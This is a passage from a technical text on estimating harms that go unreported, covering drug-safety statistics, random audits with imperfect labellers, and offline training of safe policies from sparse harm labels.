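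The variance of the estimate is approximately n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m³. Here that gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 700 to 1,300. The estimate is most sensitive to the number of shared cases, so it requires accurate matching. If matching found only 20 of the 30, the estimate would rise to 1,500.

Independence between the two sources is harder to ensure. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harms are severe and 800 are mild, and both sources are more likely to record severe ones. The first records 60 percent of severe harms and 10 percent of mild ones, and the second records 45 percent and 7.5 percent.

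| | First source | Second source | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 120 | 90 | 54 | 200 | 200 |
| Mild | 80 | 60 | 6 | 800 | 800 |
| All together | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

The sources still contain 200 and 150 harms, but the overlap has doubled, so the estimate has halved. Estimating the totals for severe and mild harms separately removes this error if the records show severity. The opposite error occurs when a case in one source is less likely to be in the other, for instance because a doctor who has told one office sees no need to tell another. If this reduced the overlap to 15, the estimate would rise to 2,000.

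One can express the dependence as an odds ratio θ, which is 1 for independent sources and greater than 1 if they tend to find the same cases. The number of harms in neither source is then

θ × (cases only in the first) × (cases only in the second)/(cases in both).

Two sources provide three counts, but there are four unknowns (N, p₁, p₂ and θ), so the analyst has to assume a value for θ. In the example with severe and mild harms, θ is 3.4, and assuming it is 1 causes the error.

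A third source makes it possible to estimate θ. Suppose someone phones users at random and finds 20 percent of all harms, regardless of severity.

| | Found by telephone | Not found by telephone |
|---|---|---|
| In both of the other sources | 12 | 48 |
| Only in the first | 28 | 112 |
| Only in the second | 18 | 72 |
| In neither | 142 | Unknown |

The left-hand column is complete, because the calls found 142 harms that both other sources missed. It gives θ = (12 × 142)/(28 × 18) = 3.4. If θ is the same in the right-hand column, the number of harms that all three sources missed is 3.4 × 112 × 72/48, which is 568 using the unrounded θ. Adding the 432 harms that at least one source found gives the correct total of 1,000.

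Log-linear models generalise this calculation. The logarithm of the expected count in each cell is a sum of terms, including one for each source and one for each pair of sources that may be dependent. Three sources give eight cells, and the seven observable ones are just enough to fit all the pairwise terms, but not to test whether the dependence between two sources changes with the third. If the telephone calls also found 60 percent of severe harms and 10 percent of mild ones, that dependence would change and the model would estimate 908 harms, which is still much closer to 1,000 than the two-source estimate of 500.

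*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) applied the two-source version to sudden kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital. An expert searched six months of patient records and found 445 cases. The national reporting database had 36 cases from the same hospital and period, 27 of which the expert had also found. The estimated total is 445 × 36/27 = 593, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 485 to 702. The reporting database therefore contained 6.1 percent of the estimated total, even though French law requires health professionals to report.

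Reporting was again uneven. The database contained an estimated 10.5 percent of the injuries that began before the patient came to hospital, but only 3.0 percent of those that began in hospital. More than half of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18 percent of the unreported ones.

Rey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test independence with only two sources, but argue that it is plausible because the department that supplied the hospital data does not usually report drug reactions. Severity could still link the sources if severe injuries were also easier to find in patient records, but the search was thorough enough that this would not change the result much. If θ were 2, the total would be 733 and the reporting rate 4.9 percent. In the earlier example with 200, 150 and 30 cases, where both sources miss most harms, the same θ would raise the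 total from 1,000 to 1,680.

The method is also less reliable when few cases appear in both sources. For injuries that began in hospital, only eight cases were in both, and the interval for the total was 235 to 494. The lower end is impossible because the two sources already contained 268 cases between them.

The best example of using three sources involves an infection rather than a drug reaction. Quattrone, Donzelli and colleagues (2020), in *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017*, linked 127 cases from the national surveillance system, 320 from laboratories and 658 from hospital discharge records. Removing duplicates left 904 cases, only 28 of which were in all three sources. A log-linear model that also allowed for age, sex, year and place estimated a total of 3,419 cases.

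The national system contained 14 percent of the known cases but only about 4 percent of the estimated total. The confidence interval for the total is very wide, from 1,364 to 5,474. The estimate may also be too high, because more than half of the hospital cases had a diagnosis of streptococcal septicaemia, which other streptococci can also cause. Patients with a different infection should not appear in the other two sources, so including them adds cases without adding overlap.

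Capture-recapture cannot count harms that no source could have found. If every source depends on a doctor recognising a reaction, the estimated total leaves out reactions that doctors do not recognise.

### Comparing reporting ratios between drugs

Regulators often have no second source and no good measure of exposure. A reporting database covers people who had a suspected reaction, but not those who took the drug without one. Regulators therefore compare the mix of reactions across drugs, an approach called disproportionality analysis. If liver injury makes up a much larger share of the reports for one drug than for others, that is a reason to investigate the drug further.

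In an invented example, drug X has 100,000 users and all other drugs together have a million. The database contains these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 80 |
| All other drugs | 50 | 400 |

The reporting odds ratio is the odds that a report about drug X concerns liver injury, divided by the same odds for other drugs:

ROR = (40/80)/(50/400) = 4.

Each count in the table is the product of the number of users, the rate of the reaction and the probability that someone reports it. Suppose the real numbers are as follows:

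| | Users harmed | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X, liver injury | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Drug X, other reactions | 2,000 | 4% | 80 |
| Other drugs, liver injury | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Other drugs, other reactions | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |

Liver injury affects 0.2 percent of people on drug X and 0.05 percent of people on other drugs, so the true ratio is also 4. The number of users cancels because it appears in both counts for the same drug. People are twice as likely to report any reaction to drug X, perhaps because it is new, and that factor cancels too. They are also five times as likely to report liver injury as other reactions, and this factor cancels as well. If the regulator had known the number of users and compared liver reports per user, it would have got a ratio of 8, because that comparison does not cancel the extra reporting for drug X.

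A change in reporting that affects only one reaction to one drug does not cancel out of the ROR. If a news story about drug X and liver injury doubles the reporting probability for that combination, the database will contain 80 such reports and the ROR will rise to 8, though the drug is no more dangerous than before. The ratio becomes less accurate even though a larger share of the cases is reported.

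Graeff and colleagues describe how reports about hormonal contraceptives changed after media coverage of the drugs' possible psychiatric effects. The share of reports that came from patients rose from 23.5 to 98.6 percent, and the share concerning anxiety and depression rose from 10.6 to 38.8 percent. If reports about other drugs had stayed the same, the second increase would have multiplied the reporting odds ratio (ROR) for anxiety and depression by about five.

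Researchers call this the notoriety effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists related distortions. In the spillover effect, attention to one drug also increases reports about similar drugs. The Weber effect is a rise in reports soon after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. It doesn't change the ROR if it affects reports of all reactions to the drug equally, but new drugs attract reports of unexpected reactions in particular.

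Masking works in the opposite direction. Suppose one of the other drugs is notorious for liver injury and adds 350 reports of it. The comparison group now has 400 reports of liver injury and 400 of other reactions. The ROR for drug X falls to 0.5, and the warning disappears. An analyst who suspects masking can leave that drug out of the comparison.

The ratio can mislead even with complete reporting, because it measures liver injury relative to the drug's other harms. If drug X caused twice as many other reactions, its ROR for liver injury would fall from 4 to 2, even though it caused just as many liver injuries. A drug that causes more of every kind of harm may not stand out. This is a serious limitation for a safety constraint, which must limit total harm.

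Regulators use disproportionality analysis to decide what to investigate. *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir* (2025) describes the method as validated and widely used, but treats its results as exploratory. Reports may also attribute an adverse event to the wrong cause. *GLP-1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (2026) notes that investigators in a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide attributed five deaths to the treatment without knowing which patients had received it. Three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

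### Modelling counts as thinned events

Regulators and health authorities often have only a series of counts, such as the number of reports per month. A thinned count model treats each count as what remains of a larger number of events after some have gone unreported. Stoner and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), assume that the true number of events y follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual model for independent events. Each event then has a probability π of entering the records, so the recorded count z follows a binomial distribution:

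y ~ Poisson(λ), z | y ~ Binomial(y, π).

Both λ and π can vary with time, place and other features. For example, a tuberculosis model might let λ depend on poverty and π on access to clinics. Once fitted, the model gives a probability distribution for the true count in each place and month, which is more useful for setting a limit than a single corrected count.

Randomly removing events from a Poisson process leaves another Poisson process, so the two steps combine into

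z ~ Poisson(πλ).

The counts depend only on the product πλ, so the ambiguity between harm and reporting arises again. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) points out that the same property that makes the model easy to fit also prevents the data from separating π from λ.

Trends in the number of reports are ambiguous for the same reason. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) notes that reports to the European database have increased, mainly because the public submitted more non-serious reports after a change in the law. If a model held π constant, its estimate of harm would rise with the number of reports.

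*Modelling Under-Reported Data* recommends that epidemic models explicitly describe how the disease spreads. This adds information because this week's infections cause next week's. Side effects do not spread between patients, so drug safety models cannot use that information.

Analysts need outside information to separate the number of events from the reporting rate. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019), which extends the model to late reports, explains that an informative prior can resolve the ambiguity. Here, the prior is a probability distribution that states what the analyst believes about the overall reporting rate before seeing the counts. If nothing else is known about the event rate λ, the counts cannot improve on that belief, however many there are. In the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, reporting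 rates ranged from 2 to 18 percent. If a regulator received an average of 50 reports a month, those rates would imply between about 280 and 2,500 actual events a month, and the rates in the other half of the studies would imply numbers outside that range.

Knowing the true count for a subset narrows the estimate much more. If an intensive search in one region found 400 events, of which 40 had been reported, the reporting rate there would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 13 percent. Applying that interval to the whole country would give an estimate of between 385 and 715 events a month, assuming that other regions report at the same rate. But a region with the staff and interest to search intensively may well report a larger share of its harms than the rest, and the national estimate would then be too low.

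## Random audits and safe limits under an uncertain reporting rate

An intensive search for harms in one region gives a reporting rate that may not apply elsewhere. An operator who holds the whole log can avoid this problem with an audit, in which experts label records drawn at random. Because the labeled records are representative of the rest, the operator doesn't have to assume anything about who reports harms or why.

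### What random labels add to a log

The log gives q(x), the share of records with features x that carry a harm report. An audit of the unreported records adds u(x), the share of them that are harmful. If there are no false reports, then

h(x) = q(x) + (1 − q(x))u(x) and e(x) = q(x)/h(x).

This separates harm from reporting, which the log alone cannot do.

In the chatbot example, experts check 1,000 of the 9,950 unreported conversations and find that 45 are harmful. If 4.5 percent of all 9,950 are harmful, there are about 448 unreported harms. Adding the 50 reported ones gives 498, so p is about 5 percent and ρ about 10 percent.

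A different random draw would have given a slightly different count. The standard error of the 4.5 percent is √(0.045 × 0.955/1,000), or 0.66 percentage points. The 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

| | Fewest harms | Estimate | Most harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of unreported conversations | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Unreported harms | 320 | 448 | 576 |
| All harms | 370 | 498 | 626 |
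| Reporting rate, ρ | 13.5% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

An audit can also correct a reversed ranking. If the short answers (action A) and the long, reassuring ones (action B) are each used 10,000 times, checking 500 unreported conversations for each action would find about 5 harms from A and 23 from B. Adding the reported harms gives estimated harm rates of about 2 percent for A and 5 percent for B, and chance would very rarely reverse that order.

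For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) ran a similar test, asking hospitals whether their own reporting systems contained harms that an earlier review had found. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the review had found harm in 299 of 770 patients and that hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. Of these events, 49 percent were missing from the hospitals' systems and another 16 percent were unclear, so the reporting rate was between 35 and 51 percent. Staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm.

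Auditors with an equally narrow definition would miss the same events. Auditors also see only what was recorded, so they may learn from a conversation with B that the advice was dangerous, but not that the user became ill three weeks later. To count such illnesses, the operator would have to contact a random sample of users.

### Correcting for auditors who make mistakes

Let r be the share of harmful records that an auditor labels as harmful, called the sensitivity. Let f be the share of harmless records that the auditor wrongly labels as harmful, called the false-positive rate. If a share u of the records is really harmful, the auditor will label as harmful a share

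m = ru + f(1 − u).

Solving for u gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

u = (m − f)/(r − f).

Suppose the auditors of the 1,000 conversations find 90 percent of harms and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless conversations. They would flag about 40 of the 45 harmful conversations and about 10 harmless ones, so m, the share flagged, would be 5.0 percent. The formula gives (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.045, which matches the true share of harmful conversations.

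The two kinds of error nearly cancel here because harm is fairly common. For rarer harms, the same auditors would produce mostly false flags:

| Real harm | Correct flags per 100,000 records | False flags per 100,000 records | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 4,050 | 955 | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

A tenfold fall in real harm, from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, would hardly change the measured rate.

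The image-sharing site Pinterest uses language models to label a random sample of content every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1 percent of views go to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong, whereas missing a tenth of violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes the labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, while requiring it to find a minimum share of violations. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violations.

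Even a judge that looks very accurate can be wrong about many of its flags. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge that flags signs of suicide risk or self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians labelled 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge correctly cleared 589 of the 594 conversations without such signs, but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. It found all six real cases, though with so few cases its sensitivity could be anywhere from 54 to 100 percent.

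The correction requires accurate values of r and f, and f matters most when harm is rare. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, had a positive rapid test for HIV. A separate study checked the test on 221 infected and 32 uninfected people, and one of the 32 tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10 percent. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating f from only 32 uninfected people.

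The corrected rate can be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often AI systems recommend items that are not in a catalogue, three of the four corrected rates for a film dataset fell below zero. One of the error rates used in the correction was estimated from three labels. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible value means the assumed error rates could not have produced the measured rate. An operator who rounded a negative rate up to zero would report no harm when the error rates were probably wrong. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, add that treating r and f as exact leaves their uncertainty out of the range.

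When sensitivity is low, the corrected rate depends heavily on the exact values of r and f. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents handling customer transactions. If such a judge flagged 10 percent of cases, the corrected rate would be between 29 and 56 percent. In one of the tests, the judge in the study flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a harm rate from that.

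### How many records an audit needs

If a share h of records is harmful, the chance that n random records include no harm is (1 − h)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when h is about 3/n. An operator who checks n records and finds no harm can therefore be 95 percent confident that the harm rate is below about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators prefer this "rule of three" in their guidance to voluntary reporting rates for stating how often a newly discovered side effect occurs.

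Ruling out a rate takes far fewer labels than measuring it:

| Harm rate | Labels needed to rule it out, if none is harmful | Labels needed to measure it to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 960,000 |

Ruling out a harm rate of 1 percent takes 299 labels if the audit finds no harms, 473 if it finds one, and 628 if it finds two. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives the sample sizes needed to keep the expected upper limit within a tenth of the true rate. At 95 percent confidence, these are 5,711 observations for a rate of 5 percent and 29,799 for 1 percent.

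A large audit can still leave a wide range of plausible harm rates if it finds few harms. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 4,800 conversations that a language model had labelled non-toxic and found four toxic ones. The estimated rate is 0.083 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.023 to 0.213 percent.

The rule of three also depends on which records are counted in n. Clinicians reviewed 600 Ash conversations and found none in which the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources to a user at risk. Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for Ash's maker, therefore give an upper limit of 0.5 percent. That limit is a share of all conversations, but only six of the 600 involved suicide risk or self-harm. Zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent among such conversations.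 Clinicians who reviewed flagged conversations from the full set of 20,000 found three failures. A random sample of 600 had a 9 percent chance of including any of those three.

Finding no harm also means little if the auditors would have missed it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a count of zero. If auditors find a share r of harms, the upper limit after n labels is 3/(rn), so at r = 0.5 the same limit requires twice as many labels as it would if auditors found every harm.

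### Checking risky records more often

A random audit can select suspicious records more often, as long as every record has some chance of selection and the operator knows that chance. The operator then weights each harm found by 1/π, where π is the record's selection probability. Weighting reports by 1/e(x) works the same way, except that the operator chooses π but has to estimate e(x).

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of the unreported conversations as risky. These contain 300 of the 450 unreported harms, and the remaining 8,950 contain the other 150. The experts check 500 conversations from each group.

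| | Conversations | Checked | Harms found | Weight | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 500 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Other | 8,950 | 500 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 150 |

The experts find about 158 harms instead of 45, which gives them many more examples to learn from. But the standard error of the estimated total only falls from 65 to 55, because finding one more or one fewer harm among the other conversations still changes the estimated total by almost 18.

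Without the weights, the estimated rate of harm would be 16 percent, three times the actual rate. The same issue arises in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), where a panel of language models checked a sample of 3,000 translated passages, deliberately chosen to include many risky ones. The panel found major errors in 6.9 percent of the sample, but the weighted estimate for the full collection is 2.9 percent.

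At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. A small constant added to the score lets even items with very low scores enter the sample. Dobi and colleagues note that a worse risk score mostly widens the range and does not bias the estimate, because the weights account for it. They also sample the records for measuring r and f this way, since a labelling model may make more mistakes on risky content.

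A detector can improve the estimate even when the audit sample is completely random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator that adds a correction to the audit's harm rate:

harm rate in the audit + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the audit).

Here λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose a detector flags 3.6 percent of all unreported conversations but only 3.0 percent of those in the audit. The audit probably contains too few harmful conversations by chance, so the correction raises the estimate. With the earlier detector, which finds 80 percent of harms and raises no false alarms, λ is close to 1 and the standard error falls from 0.66 to 0.30 percentage points. Without the detector, the same precision would take almost five times as many labels.

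### Certified safety curation

An audit can also check the data a policy learns from. Haroon and Fleming's certified safety curation selects episodes that look safe and uses random labels to test the selection before training on it.

The method first gives every episode a safety score. A neural network learns from comparisons of short clips to assign higher values to safer situations, and an episode's score is the average value over its steps. A labeller then reviews 200 episodes drawn at random from the whole log, marking each one unsafe if it went over its cost budget and safe otherwise.

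The next step tests whether the best-scoring 15 percent of episodes are safe enough, which in the main experiments means that at most 25 percent of them are unsafe. In a log of 2,000 episodes, the top 15 percent would be 300 episodes, and about 30 of the 200 labels would fall among them. If the selection exceeded the 25 percent limit, at least 76 of the 300 would be unsafe. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, then gives at most an 8 percent chance that four or fewer of the 30 labeled episodes would be unsafe. This is below the permitted 10 percent, so a selection with four or fewer unsafe labels passes. A selection with five fails, because the chance of finding five or fewer could be as high as 18 percent.

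If the selection passes, the method lowers the score threshold to admit more episodes and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed. If even the top 15 percent fails, the method returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. In either case, the policy learns by imitating the selected episodes.

The policies stayed within their cost budgets on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but only four received a certificate. Many of the refusals to certify were correct, because no threshold gave a selection that was less than 25 percent unsafe. Others happened because there were too few labels. In the example, finding more than 4 unsafe episodes out of 30 (13 percent) is enough to prevent the audit from showing that the true rate is below 25 percent.

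The 10 percent error limit applies to all draws of the 200 labels, including those where the method refuses to issue a certificate, so more than 10 percent of the certificates it does issue can be wrong. On one walking-robot task, the method issued a certificate in at most about 1 percent of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. A certificate is more trustworthy on a task where the method would usually issue one.

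A certificate applies to the training set, not to the policy. On a swimming-robot task, 14.5 percent of the selection was unsafe, well within the limit, but the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming also ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes. The upper limit on average cost was within budget for 10 of the 15 tasks. Direct testing gives stronger evidence about a policy, but it requires running the policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

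The labels in these experiments were exact. Flipping up to 30 percent of the clip comparisons caused no false certificates, but the comparisons affect only the scores. Errors in the 200 labels would undermine the test. If a labeller missed a fifth of unsafe episodes, a selection that was 30 percent unsafe would appear to be 24 percent unsafe. An operator who knew the size of this error could correct for it by lowering the limit used in the test to 20 percent.

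A chatbot operator would also need a much stricter limit than 25 percent. With 200 labels, no task received a certificate at 5 percent. This is unsurprising, because even if 5 percent of the selection were unsafe, 30 labels from it would include no unsafe episode about a fifth of the time. At a 1 percent limit, the operator would need to label 230 episodes within the selection and find them all harmless, which would take about 1,500 labels overall if the selection were the top 15 percent.

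### Bounds on harm when the reporting rate is uncertain

After an audit, the operator knows the reporting probability only within a range, from e_min to e_max. If recorded harm is q, real harm lies between

q/e_max and q/e_min.

In the chatbot example, recorded harm of 0.5 percent and a reporting rate between 8 and 13.5 percent imply real harm of about 3.7 to 6.3 percent. If e_min is zero, the recorded rate gives no upper limit on real harm.

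When actions have different ranges of possible reporting rates, the bounds on their true harm rates can overlap. Suppose harm from A is reported with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and harm from B with probability between 0.05 and 0.2. A recorded harm rate of 1.0 percent for A then implies a true rate of 1.4 to 3.3 percent, and a recorded rate of 0.5 percent for B implies a true rate of 2.5 to 10 percent. These ranges do not prove that A is safer, but a system that compares the upper bounds will choose A.

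If the reporting rate could be as low as e_min, training must keep recorded harm below e_min × d to keep real harm within a budget d. For a budget of 1 percent and an e_min of 8 percent, that limit is 0.08 percent. Using the central estimate of the reporting rate, 10 percent, would raise the limit to 0.10 percent.

The stricter limit makes the chatbot less useful. Suppose it can either answer a question in full or refer the user to a professional, and referrals carry no risk. If full answers cause harm 5 percent of the time, a budget of 1 percent allows full answers to 20 percent of questions. At the upper bound of 6.3 percent, the same budget allows full answers to only 16 percent.

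| True harm per full answer | Full answers allowed if the operator knew this | Real harm with 20% full answers (central estimate) | Real harm with 16% full answers (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 5.0% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 6.3% | 16% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

If the central estimate is right, the cautious operator gives a fifth fewer full answers than the budget allows. If harm is actually 3.7 percent, the operator gives about 40 percent fewer. An operator who uses the central estimate goes over budget whenever harm is higher than estimated, which happens about half the time. A larger audit reduces the cautious operator's shortfall. With 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, the upper bound would fall to about 5.6 percent, which would allow full answers to 18 percent of questions.

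### Evidence on limiting the upper bound

Training can make a central estimate of harm too low more than half the time, because it favours policies that look less harmful in the data than they are. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compared limits on the central estimate with limits on an upper bound in randomly generated decision problems. When the policy that produced the log had exceeded the limit, only the upper-bound version generally stayed within it, though it gave up some reward when the dataset was very small. In simulated robot tasks, the central-estimate version frequently exceeded the limit.

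Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost during training, then tests the finished model on held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is above the allowed limit, the method returns no model. They compared it with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost without a margin. In one training run at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

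Caution did not make the model less helpful in this comparison. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model's answer more helpful 55 times and the Safe RLHF model's 30 times. These were small models, though, and an operator should not assume that caution will leave helpfulness unchanged elsewhere.

Both studies allow for errors due to limited data but treat the recorded or learned costs as correct. With missing reports, their upper bounds would apply to recorded harm, so the operator would still have to divide by e_min. In the chatbot example, a 1 percent budget allows recorded harm of 0.08 percent, or eight reports per 10,000 conversations. But a version that drew eight reports in 10,000 conversations could have a long-run average of 14. To be 95 percent confident that the average is no more than eight, the operator could accept at most three reports.

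Even this calculation assumes that the reporting range from the old version holds for the new one, which would not be true after a move from A to B. The operator can avoid this assumption by releasing the new version to a few users and auditing a random sample of their conversations. If the auditors find no harm in 299 conversations and miss nothing, the harm rate among those users is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever share of harms the users report.

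## Training a safe policy from a few reported harms and many unlabelled records

An audit can measure the harm a policy causes, but the operator still has to train a policy, often from only a few episodes known to be harmful and a large log that nobody has checked. Several recent algorithms learn from such data, and researchers have tested them mostly on simulated robots.

### Penalising, filtering and reweighting

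An estimate of harm can enter training as a penalty, so that the policy maximises reward minus λ times the estimated cost. It can also determine which behaviour the policy imitates. A filter keeps only the episodes whose estimated cost is below some threshold, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions in them. Haroon and Fleming's certified safety curation works this way. Reweighting keeps every episode but gives costly ones less influence, for example through the weight

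w(τ) = exp(−Ĉ(τ)/β),

where Ĉ(τ) is the estimated cost of episode τ. At β = 0.5, raising an episode's estimated cost by 1 cuts its weight by 86 percent.

A wrong estimate of harm usually does less damage when it is used to filter data for imitation than when it is used as a penalty. Maximising reward pushes the policy towards harms that nobody reports, whereas imitation roughly reproduces whatever harm is left in the data. Suppose 500 of the chatbot operator's 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the filter removes 400 of them and no harmless ones. Harm remains in 100 of 9,600 conversations, or 1.0 percent. If the filter detects only the kind of harm that users report, and so removes only 100 of the 500, harm remains in 400 of 9,900 conversations, or 4.0 percent. The filter then achieves little, but the new policy is still no worse than the old one.

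A very strict filter can increase the share of harmful conversations in the training data. If the operator kept only the 1,500 conversations with the lowest estimated cost, they could include all 400 overlooked harms, and 27 percent of the conversations used to train the policy would then be harmful.

### Subtracting the harmful behaviour

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), assume that two policies produced the unlabelled data, one safe and one harmful. Let d(s, a) measure how often a policy is in situation s and takes action a, with later steps counting for slightly less. If a share p of the unlabelled data comes from the harmful policy, then

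d_unlabelled = (1 − p) d_safe + p d_harmful.

The labelled episodes also come from the harmful policy, so they give an estimate of d_harmful. Subtracting it leaves the safe behaviour:

d_safe = (d_unlabelled − p d_harmful)/(1 − p).

SafeDICE first trains a classifier to distinguish steps in the labelled episodes from unlabelled steps. The classifier's output gives the ratio d_unlabelled/d_harmful for each step, and the smallest ratio in the log is the estimate of p. This works if the harmful policy often does something that the safe policy almost never does, because the ratio for that behaviour is then close to p. The method therefore needs a pure region, as the estimators for a single reporting rate do. SafeDICE then looks for weights that make the unlabelled data match the safe behaviour, while requiring that some policy could produce the weighted data. Finally, it trains the new policy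 to imitate the weighted data.

Without a pure region, the estimate of p is again too high. Taking the minimum over a whole log is also fragile, because one overconfident classifier output could bring the estimate close to zero, and the method would then subtract almost nothing.

The subtraction has a worse effect on harms that are never labelled. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives wrong doses, which users report, and sometimes discourages users from seeing a doctor, which they don't report. The table gives shares of all answers. Harmful conversations also contain many ordinary answers.

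| | Unlabelled log | Reported harmful conversations | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Discourages seeing a doctor | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Other answers | 75% | 60% | 80% |

The smallest ratio is 10/40, so the method sets p to 0.25. It removes the wrong doses completely, but the share of answers that discourage a doctor's visit rises from 15 to 20 percent. The method attributes all of these answers to the safe policy because none occur in the reported conversations.

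Jang and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by drawing the labelled and unlabelled harms from the same policy, which amounts to assuming SCAR. They used 10 to 80 labelled harmful episodes and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled episodes.

| Share of episodes that violate the limit | Cart with a pole | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the unlabelled data | 48% | 22% | 38% |
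| SafeDICE | 34% | 0% | 24% |
| COptiDICE, trained with true rewards and costs | 6% | 1% | 16% |

SafeDICE reduced violations on every task, though a method with full cost information did much better on two of them. In further tests with the walker, between 20 and 80 percent of the unlabelled episodes were harmful, and SafeDICE was safer than the alternatives at every proportion. Harms would probably be much rarer in a chat log.

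### Learning costs from comparisons

SafeMIL, the method of Burnwal and colleagues, learns a cost for each step by comparing groups of episodes, called bags. A harmful bag contains K episodes drawn at random from the labelled harms, and an unlabelled bag contains K episodes from the rest of the data. The score of a bag B is the average estimated cost of its episodes:

score(B) = (1/K) Σ_τ Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t).

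Here ĉ is the learned cost of a step, between 0 and 1, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later steps. Training minimises the average, over many pairs of bags, of

−log[exp(score(B_harmful))/(exp(score(B_harmful)) + exp(score(B_unlabelled)))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons. The loss is small when the harmful bag has the higher score. The policy then imitates all the unlabelled episodes, using the exponential weights above.

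Comparing single episodes could go wrong because an unlabelled episode may be just as harmful as a labelled one. If α is the share of safe episodes in the unlabelled set, a bag of K unlabelled episodes contains at least one safe episode with probability

1 − (1 − α)^K.

If all harmful episodes have similar costs, one safe episode gives the unlabelled bag a lower true average cost, so the formula also gives the probability that the comparison is correct. With α = 0.5, that probability is 50 percent for single episodes and 99.6 percent for bags of eight. Using bags helps less when harms are rare. In the chatbot log, 95.5 percent of the unlabelled conversations are safe, so comparisons of single conversations would already be correct that often.

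The condition about similar costs is harder to satisfy in a harm log. Suppose each reported harm has a cost of 1, while 4.5 percent of the unlabelled conversations contain an unreported harm with a cost of 30. Large unlabelled bags then have an average cost of 1.35, which is higher than that of the harmful bags, and training enforces the wrong order.

Even with similar costs, training gives too low a cost to a kind of harm that occurs only in the unlabelled set. Lowering the score of an unlabelled bag always reduces the loss, so training pushes the harm's cost towards zero unless the harm resembles a reported one. When the cost is near zero, the policy imitates the harm at almost full weight.

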